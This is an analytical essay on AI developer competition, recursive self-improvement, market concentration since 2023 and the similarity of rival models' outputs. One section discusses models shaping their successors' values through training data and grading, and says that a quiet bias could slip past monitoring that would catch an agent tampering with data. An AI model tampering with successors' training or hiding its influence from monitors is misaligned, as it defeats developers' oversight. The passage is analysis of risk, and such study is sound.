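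Of the recorded traits, licences are the closest to values, because some of them state what a developer does not want people to do with its model. In about 15% of 320,000 cases, a fine-tuned model had a different licence from its parent, and most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for Gemma, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the terms too. Descendants of Gemma with a different licence most often have Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such conditions. Laufer and colleagues point out that some of these changes may breach the parent's terms. Once a developer has published its weights, it apparently has little control over which of its terms still apply to later generations of the model.

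## Whether AI-built successors widen a developer's lead

Followers can copy only what a leader has already built. AI systems do a growing share of the research behind new models, so the developer with the best model may also have the best tool for building the next one. If that advantage compounds, the leader could improve its models faster than rivals can copy them, and models from one lineage could end up doing most of the demanding work.

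### How the loop affects a lead

A model can help to build its successor by writing code, running experiments and suggesting better training methods, and the successor can then do the same work better. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this loop using algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If a 1% rise in A raises the rate of further improvement by E%, then

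rate of improvement ∝ Aᴱ.

Percentage growth slows over time when E is below 1, stays constant when E equals 1 (exponential growth), and speeds up when E is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the last case a self-sustaining acceleration, because it doesn't require extra researchers or chips.

In their basic model, E is the sum of a direct effect and the loop through AI:

E = s + r × c.

Here s is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, r measures how strongly research responds to more capable AI, and c measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. In industries from farming to semiconductors, s is well below 1, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. If s were 0.4 and c were 1, progress would slow down at r = 0.5 and accelerate at r = 0.7.

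The value of E also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose a leader's capability after t months is 1/(12 − t) and a follower's is 1/(15 − t). This corresponds to E = 2 if capability is proportional to A. The table compares the leader's advantage in this case and in two others that start from the same ratio of capabilities.

| Month | Accelerating growth, 1/(T − t) | Exponential growth, equal rates | Linear growth, equal rates |
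|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 9 | 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |
| 11 | 4 times | 1.25 times | 1.13 times |

With accelerating growth, the follower stays exactly three months behind, but the capability gap keeps widening. The other two columns can also describe a constant three-month lag, so the lag alone doesn't show whether the leader's advantage is growing. The accelerating formula can't hold for long, since it gives the leader infinite capability at month 12.

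### What can slow the loop down

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. If AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The compute needed for experiments may be a harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If good ideas still have to be tested in large experiments, a developer with better AI researchers but no more chips than its rivals will gain little. The lead would then go to the company with the most compute.

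AI is also likely to improve some parts of training more than others. If two stages each use half the compute, eliminating one stage's compute use only halves the total. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. A spurt could give one developer a large lead without making it permanent.

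The acceleration may also be limited mainly to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. A developer could then be far ahead in designing algorithms but only slightly ahead in giving advice, where its model's values matter more.

Revenue can strengthen the loop, because a company with a better model can earn more and buy more chips and data. This could favour the leader even when research feedback alone would not accelerate. But AI developers currently fund most of their spending with outside investment, so a follower that attracts investors can keep up without matching the leader's sales.

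### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic has begun to publish an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no humans). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involves at least close collaboration between Claude and people, and none of it is fully autonomous.

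Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. The index is therefore partly Claude's assessment of its own role, and a systematic error in Claude's judgement could affect the result.

AI can do a large share of the work without a large increase in speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. For example, if AI doubled the speed of tasks that take up 90% of working time and the rest stayed the same, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

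In an earlier survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate, reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR, which evaluates AI systems, also points to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR thinks Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it automates all of it.

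Cunningham and colleagues use the survey figure to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests into one score, with GPT-5 at 150. They estimate that doubling compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. Under these assumptions, acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

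Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Meeting it would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

The margin is less secure than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests that research inputs are now growing faster than assumed in the calculation, which would raise the threshold.

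An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the return over those eight was about 19% per point. If the real gain was twofold, which is more than Anthropic claimed in August, the return over the same eight was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining now but seems to be getting stronger.

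Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions are one sign that AI systems are getting better at AI research. Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Even then, progress might not accelerate, because research could get harder faster than AI systems got better at it.

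### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

These figures are for individual models, and a company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days in a row. Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but the table in Epoch AI's study of leads puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

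Leads have stayed short even though progress has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear evidence that AI is speeding up research. At 15 points a year, a seven-week lead equals about two points. Using the figure of 9% per point, which is probably too high, that lead would make the leader's research about a fifth more productive.

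Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best of them lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points. The four-month figure treats an open model as caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. If each point makes research 9% more productive, an 8-point gap would make research about twice as productive with the best closed model as with the best open one.

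Epoch AI had previously found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The extra month in the newer estimate is weak evidence that leaders are pulling away, particularly given the uncertainty in the scores. Tracking the gap in points would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues treat equal steps on the index as equal percentage gains in capability, so on their scale the gap in points would keep widening if the leader accelerated, even if the lag in months stayed constant. But there is no agreed unit of capability, and a different scale could give a different ratio of capabilities.

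### Models that developers do not release

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it warns that leading closed developers sometimes keep their most capable models private for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. For both reasons, the published gap between closed and open models could understate the real one.

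If the leading developers all keep their best models private for three months, their public scores are equally out of date, and the gaps between them should still be about right. If only the leader does this, its real lead is three months longer than the public scores show, or nearly 4 points at the recent rate of progress. An open-weight developer that released its models immediately would then be seven months behind the leader instead of four.

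A developer that keeps a model private loses sales and user data, but it can still use the model for research. It also prevents rivals from training on the model's outputs or using it in their own research. If models become more useful for building their successors, private use becomes more valuable, and developers have more reason to withhold their best models. Public rankings, which would omit those models, could then become less reliable just as leads began to widen.

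*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and argues that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees' access. Access to Anthropic alone would show how far its unreleased models are ahead of its public ones, but comparing them directly with rivals' unreleased models would require similar access at those companies.

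### How a model can pass its values to its successor

If AI systems help build their successors, they may also influence their successors' values. The most direct way is by writing training data. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a small share of synthetic documents was enough to change how models behaved. Even when people choose the topic, the model that writes such documents determines the examples, the tone and what counts as good behaviour. If that model and its successor share a base model, the documents could also pass on traits unrelated to their content, through subliminal learning.

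A model can also grade its successor's answers. Suppose a developer's constitution calls for both honesty and kindness, and the grader slightly prefers kindness when they conflict. Each grade may be defensible, but after many thousands of grades the successor will have learned to prefer kindness too. Anthropic already uses both routes when training models on its constitution, although this doesn't show how much of a grader's leaning the successor picks up.

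A model could also influence its successor less directly by doing alignment research, which studies how to give models the intended values and check that they have them. The model could choose which tests to run, which odd results to investigate or which training method to recommend. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. AI systems therefore seem to play a substantial part in Anthropic's safety work, though compute is a poor measure of this because safety research often needs little of it.

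What matters over many generations is whether an inherited fault fades or grows. Let d be the distance between a model's values and the values its developer intended, and suppose each successor inherits a fraction λ (lambda) of that distance. After n generations the distance is

λⁿ × d.

With λ = 0.5, about 3% of the original fault remains after five generations. With λ = 0.9, about 59% remains, and with λ = 1.1 the fault has grown by about 61%.

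Earlier experiments suggest that a leaning can either fade or grow. The leanings that Christian and colleagues' reward models inherited from their base models became weaker with more training data, whereas Liu and colleagues' models leaned further than the data they learned from. Neither experiment followed a value through a series of successors, so λ can't be estimated from them. A better test would have small models with a known leaning write the data and grade the answers for their successors, and would measure the leaning after each generation.

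A developer can correct a fault at any generation, but only if someone notices it. Anthropic checks all its agents' actions before they take effect and blocks about one in 47,000. It also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and escalates about 50 of them to people. These checks might catch an agent that tampered with training data. A small preference spread over thousands of reasonable grades would be much harder to notice, because each transcript could look normal on its own.

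Inheritance of this kind could help preserve diversity if each developer used its own models to build their successors, since differences between lineages would last longer. It would reduce diversity if many developers relied on one leading model to write their training data and grade their models' answers. It would also make a single dominant lineage more dangerous, because its mistakes could persist through many generations.

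### Whether one developer could pull away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme outcome in 2014. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country, or even a company, could reach this position through economic growth alone. In its main example, output follows

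Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. This is the 1/(T − t) formula multiplied by a constant, with T = 1/(kY₀), so an economy that starts out larger also grows faster.

In Forethought's scenario for a company, the first developer to automate AI research makes rapid progress and gains a temporary monopoly on the best models. It could prolong the monopoly by buying most of the available compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world, which Forethought estimates has about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would have $512 trillion after nine months if its capital doubled every month. Forethought originally estimated that doubling would take about a year, in which case the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after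 nine months. Forethought later said that faster doubling was more plausible after a rapid improvement in AI software, but it still considers the scenario unlikely.

A developer could dominate AI without outgrowing the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration could turn a small difference in technical skill between companies into a very large difference in capability and power. Customers with demanding work would then have a strong reason to use the leading lineage, whatever they thought of its values.

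Copying is the main counter to a widening lead, but followers have to copy faster as progress accelerates. In the example with T = 12, a follower that reproduces the leader's results after three months still falls further behind in relative terms. To hold the ratio at 1.25, it would have to cut the delay to about three weeks by month 9 and about one week by month 11. A four-month lag, like the one Epoch AI measured for open-weight models, would be far too long.

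Forethought expects that a country that wants to outgrow the rest would find it very hard to stop others from copying its technology, partly because its own companies compete to sell to the world. It thinks a single company would find this easier, since it can coordinate its own trades. But competition still gives each company a reason to sell access to its best models, and rivals can use that access in their own research where the terms allow it. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. If small developers could buy the same AI help, automated research would make it easier for them to compete, at least where talent is scarcer than compute.

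A lead can also end because progress slows. Suppose capability in the example can't rise above 1. The leader reaches this limit at month 11, and the follower catches up at month 14. The leader benefits permanently only if it uses those three months to gain something its rivals can't easily take back, such as most of the chips or a favourable law. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, and the leader might slow down voluntarily. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer would only change who leads, which is plausible when the typical lead lasts seven weeks.

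Rivals could also combine their resources. Forethought points out that even the largest economy can't outgrow the others if they trade with one another and together produce more than it does. The same applies to AI developers if combining resources speeds up their research. If a leader has 40% of the resources and three rivals have 20% each, the rivals could grow faster than the leader by pooling their chips and research. But if they also trained one model together, the market would go from four lineages to two.

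## Market shares and turnover among AI developers since 2023

By most measures, the AI market is less concentrated than it was in 2023, even though high training costs, feedback from user data and automated research all favour the largest developers. The size of the decline depends on whether one counts money, tokens or users, and on whether two companies that sell the same model count as one supplier or two.

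### The fall in concentration

At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce. The squares of these percentages contribute 2,470 to the HHI. If many small companies split the other 24%, the market had about four effective companies. However, Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Counting both companies' sales under one lineage gives that lineage 69% of spending and raises the HHI to at least 4,810, which leaves about two effective lineages. The figures omit Llama because they measure spending and Meta gave Llama away.

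Rivals caught up with OpenAI in capability before they did in sales. By September 2024, 14 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, but OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a longer series. It covers inference services, the sale of access to language models by the token, so it leaves out most spending on chatbot subscriptions.

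| Quarter | HHI | Effective number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| 2024 Q1 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| 2024 Q3 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| 2025 Q1 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| 2026 Q1 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

Over these three years OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the combined share of the four largest companies fell from about 95% to 81%. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. Du had no data on company sales and estimated the shares from proxies, without naming them. DeepSeek's prices are so low that it is unlikely to have earned 13% of the industry's revenue, so the proxies probably reflect usage more than revenue.

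Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that competition authorities have less reason to hurry. The series only partly supports this, because the index has nearly stopped falling. It dropped by 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and 204 in the third. Du also calls the market "moderately concentrated" based on a threshold of 2,500. American merger guidelines have used 1,800 since 2023, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated.

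New competitors have also had a limited effect on prices. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1 arrived a few months later at $0.55, which Du takes as proof that OpenAI's price reflected market power rather than cost. DeepSeek's entry removed the premium on that generation of models, but the premium returned with the next one. By the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI was charging $10 for o3, about 23 times the average price of models without reasoning.

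### Changes of leader during 2025

The most detailed evidence on turnover comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can use hundreds of models through one account. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines daily figures on OpenRouter's use with company-level records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third works partly at Amazon, which also rents out models.

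Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. Anthropic reached 50% early in the year, after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google passed 40% by mid-year with its Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. DeepSeek peaked at 20%. In late August xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model, and quickly took share from Google and Anthropic.

A company's market share can fall even if it keeps all its customers. If it serves 40 of 100 units of use and a newcomer attracts 25 units of new use, its share falls from 40% to 32%. Demirer and colleagues found little sign of immediate switching when Grok Code Fast 1 came out, so new use may account for much of xAI's gain.

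Individual models gained and lost share even faster than companies did. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of all use that month, up from about 30% in September and zero in February, when none of them had been released. But customers can change models without changing lineages. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash was hardly affected.

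Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of the same marketplace, notes that this loyalty looks odd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60% on a programming test without its reasoning mode. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%, yet Claude remained more popular in the weeks after Gemini's release. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that the tests missed, a stronger brand, or better integration with programming tools. Any of these would allow a developer to survive without the best or cheapest model, but only the first would mean that the model itself was different.

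The market is more concentrated within each kind of work than overall. In translation the HHI for 2025 was close to 8,000, about the same as in a market where one company has nearly 90% of use and a single rival has the rest. In programming, health and marketing it was between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to two or three equal companies. The overall HHI can be lower because different companies lead in different fields. If one company did all the translation and another did an equal amount of programming, each field would have an HHI of 10,000, but the combined HHI would be 5,000. An overall figure can therefore overstate the diversity available to people asking about one subject, such as their health.

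Demirer and colleagues also report that the HHI within a field is about the same whether they count models or developers. They infer that the models in use often come from one developer, but the similar values suggest that each developer probably has only one popular model in each field. A developer with two models at 30% each would add 1,800 to the index by model and 3,600 to the index by developer, so the two indices would differ if developers often had several popular models in a field.

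### Many open developers with little revenue

The cumulative number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. This counts every developer that has ever appeared there, so it can't fall when one drops out. Seventy-five of the 85 publish their models' weights. The number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April to December.

The number of companies that host models grew even faster, from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers host open-weight models, and at least ten companies offer each of the 14 most widely hosted of these models. These hosts compete on price and speed but serve the same weights, so having more of them does not add lineages.

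Open-weight models are about 90% cheaper than closed models that do equally well on standard tests, but people use them less. In their introduction, Demirer and colleagues put the open models' share of tokens consistently below 30%. Their detailed results, however, show it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, before use of xAI's closed model grew rapidly, and returning to 25% by December. The detailed results are more credible because they match the month-by-month data.

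The tests may miss some of what closed models do better, or customers may worry about privacy, support and unfamiliar brands. Either way, open models' share of tokens overstates their share of revenue. If a quarter of all tokens sell for a tenth of the price of the rest, they bring in only about 3% of revenue, and the developer of an open model has to share that with other companies that host it. Open developers supply a good part of the diversity on OpenRouter, but their sales there can cover very little of the cost of training their next models.

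Demand for models with older capabilities gives smaller developers some chance to compete. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7 on a combined index of test results, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, so many customers evidently did not think the best model was worth its price. The average score of the models people used ranged from 0.32 for translation to 0.51 for programming.

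### Using several models at once

If companies routinely spread their work over several models, a mistake by one model would do less harm and switching would be easier. Microsoft's records show this practice, known as multihoming, becoming more common. The share of companies on Azure that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% by June 2025.

Most companies that used two or more models gave over 90% of their use to one. A company that splits its tokens 90 to 10 between two models uses only 1.2 effective models. Demirer and colleagues think most of these companies are experimenting with alternatives rather than relying on several models for different tasks, although a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15% of their use.

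These figures also count models, not lineages. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a company that moved some of its work from GPT-4o to a smaller OpenAI model would count as multihoming even though it depended on a single developer. The share of companies that divided their work between lineages was presumably lower.

Fradkin found more mixing on OpenRouter, where users of the programming tools Cline and Roo Code chose Claude most often but also used Gemini and DeepSeek heavily. However, each user of an app may prefer one model, so several lineages can coexist in a market where hardly any customer compares them. Having several lineages still gives some protection if one goes wrong, but the lack of comparison weakens the argument that users of different models will notice one another's mistakes.

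### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's service for renting models processed in the second quarter alone. Using April 2025 prices, Fradkin valued OpenRouter's traffic at just over $200,000 a day, or about $73 million a year. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that businesses were spending $3.5 billion on access to models at the start of 2025 and $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. By these estimates, OpenRouter's share of that spending was about 1% to 2%.

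OpenRouter's 1% or 2% is also unrepresentative. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app, and businesses such as banks that get Claude for their staff through a contract with Anthropic or a cloud company. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps. Programming makes up nearly half of its recent use, and role-play, in which a model takes on a character, about 15%.

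Because OpenRouter sells easy switching between models, it also attracts people who want to switch. Its changes of leader therefore probably exaggerate turnover in the wider market. They are better evidence of what customers can do when switching is easy than of what most customers do. For example, OpenAI had a fairly small share of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, although it earned more that year than any other specialised AI developer.

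### Revenue and users in 2026

Revenue figures include the direct sales that OpenRouter's data leave out, and they show Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.96 billion, according to a later version of the filing cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was about $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past.

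If OpenAI earned the $13 billion that Goldstein and Salib expected for 2025, it had about 74% of the two companies' combined revenue that year. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 37%, which put it well behind the other company. An HHI for these two companies alone would have fallen only from about 6,100 to 5,300. A change of leader can put a different company's values in the leading position and still leave the market almost as concentrated as before.

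Du's series ends with the first quarter of 2026 and looks out of date, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in that quarter to $17 billion in the third.

The order could change again. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from over 140% to 47% in the third quarter, while OpenAI's reached nearly 50%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). An earlier figure was about $70 billion. Part of the revision reflects different accounting, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026), so the lower figure should not be taken to mean that sales collapsed.

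OpenAI's position is very different when measured by users instead of revenue. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives this as 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay by the token. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the number of customers paying it at least $100,000 a year grew from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026. A developer with many private users has more influence on what people read and believe, while one that sells mainly to businesses has more influence on how companies write software and handle documents. Revenue is a poor measure of which of the two matters more for the spread of values.

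Current revenue is also a poor predictor of which companies will last. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million that quarter, after a profitable second quarter.

### Ties between chips, clouds and models

Market shares are calculated as if developers were independent, which is increasingly untrue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.7% of the company and Google held 13.7%. Google therefore owns part of a direct rival to Gemini. If Claude wins a customer from Gemini, Google's shareholding entitles it to 13.7% of any profit Anthropic makes on that customer. This gives Google slightly less reason to undercut Anthropic, and weaker price competition leaves room for more developers.

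Neither Amazon nor Google controls Anthropic through its shares. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and an independent trust elects four of the seven directors. Both companies have more influence as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services, about $114.5 billion on Google's and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's over seven to ten years. It also expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Several of Anthropic's competitors therefore also rent out the computers that Claude runs on.

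Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Almost $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Many of these agreements can't be cancelled, so a fall in demand could quite quickly turn a leading developer into a takeover target.

Other deals in 2026 were outright purchases of companies at a different level of the industry. Nvidia agreed to buy the model repository Hugging Face, and SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that gives its users a choice of models. Both purchases give the buyer some control over how people find models made by its rivals or its own customers. SpaceX could make Grok the default in Cursor, for instance, and many programmers would probably keep it. Neither purchase removes a lineage the way Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection did.

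### The shakeout among American car makers

Industries that begin with many competitors often lose most of them, even while sales grow. Economists call this a shakeout, and the American car industry is the standard example. More than 500 companies entered it in its first twenty years. The number in business at one time peaked at about 270 in 1909 and fell to about nine by 1941, although Americans were buying many times more cars by then. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than four-fifths of the industry's output.

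In *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996) and later work, the economist Steven Klepper attributed shakeouts to the fact that large companies gain more from research. Suppose a better production method costs $1 million to develop and saves $10 a car. A company that makes 200,000 cars a year saves $2 million in the first year, while one that makes 20,000 saves $200,000 and may never recover the cost. The large company therefore improves its methods faster, lowers its price and grows, which makes the next improvement worth more to it. As prices fall, newcomers stop entering and small producers leave. Companies that started early have an advantage because they have had longer to grow.

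An AI developer that serves ten times as many tokens gains ten times as much from a method that makes each token slightly cheaper. A shakeout can therefore happen even if rivals copy every improvement after a year, since the larger developer will have paid for another by then.

William Abernathy and James Utterback offer another explanation, based on the product's design. Early car buyers could choose between steam, electric and petrol. Once the market settled on a dominant design, the basic form that nearly every maker adopts, companies competed mainly on how cheaply they could produce it, and those that were good at something else had to leave the market. A dominant design reduces the diversity of products even if many companies survive, whereas Klepper's mechanism reduces the number of companies even if their products remain different.

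### Whether AI is on the same path

Du describes the falling share of the four largest AI companies as consistent with Klepper's work, but the decline fits at most the beginning of the pattern Klepper described. The number of car makers also rose for more than a decade before it fell, so one would expect a few years of new entrants and a falling HHI whether or not a shakeout is coming.

The number of active developers that train their own leading models would be more informative. If it fell for several years while total use kept growing, AI would be following the car industry. No new developer of closed models joined the ten on OpenRouter in the last eight months of 2025. This could be an early sign, and Demirer and colleagues interpret it as evidence of a maturing market. But eight months on one marketplace is a short record, and the count would not have shown a developer leaving. The deals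 in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google took over the staff of smaller developers in 2024 are better evidence that developers have begun to leave the market.

Continued wins by early entrants would also be evidence of a shakeout, but so far early entrants have not won consistently. OpenAI had a long head start and has lost its lead in revenue to a company that earned $41 million in 2023. DeepSeek and xAI both started late and gained large shares of OpenRouter within months. In Klepper's account, such upsets become rarer as the leaders grow. The comparison with cars would be much stronger if the same two or three companies were still ahead in several years and their costs per token were falling faster than those of their smaller rivals.

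The main evidence against it would be lasting demand for different kinds of model. If most customers remain satisfied with less than the best, and different developers keep leading in different fields, a company can survive without matching the leader's size. The figures for 2025 offer some support for this, but they mostly describe app developers, and demand could shift towards frontier models as companies give AI longer and harder tasks.

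A shakeout in AI could also be harder to see than the one among car makers, because it could reduce the number of lineages without reducing the number of companies. A car company that could not afford to develop its own vehicles had to close or sell itself, but an AI company that stops training base models can stay in business under its own name by fine-tuning someone else's.

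## How similar the outputs and values of rival models are

Even if every surviving developer trained its own base models, those models might still give much the same answers. Separate lineages would then add little diversity of values. Researchers have begun to measure how similar rival models are, but different studies measure different kinds of similarity. Two models can use the same wording, express the same idea in different words, make the same mistakes, or set the same priorities when values conflict. One kind of similarity is weak evidence of another. Two models that both compare time to a river may disagree about immigration, and a blunt model may refuse the same requests as a polite one.

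### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known evidence that models answer alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected real requests that have many acceptable answers, such as a request for a motto, and gave 100 of them to each of 25 models, repeating each request 50 times. They then used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

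Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. If the models were perfectly distinct, all 50 would have come from one model. In their main example, a request for a metaphor about time, they reported that the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

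Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute both the example and the baseline. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and used a language model to identify what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the same method found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

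This correction is not very reassuring for anyone who wants diversity, because one dominant idea is less diverse than two common ones. Among answers that used only one metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but point out that a better prompt could draw out the rare ideas. When they told the models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

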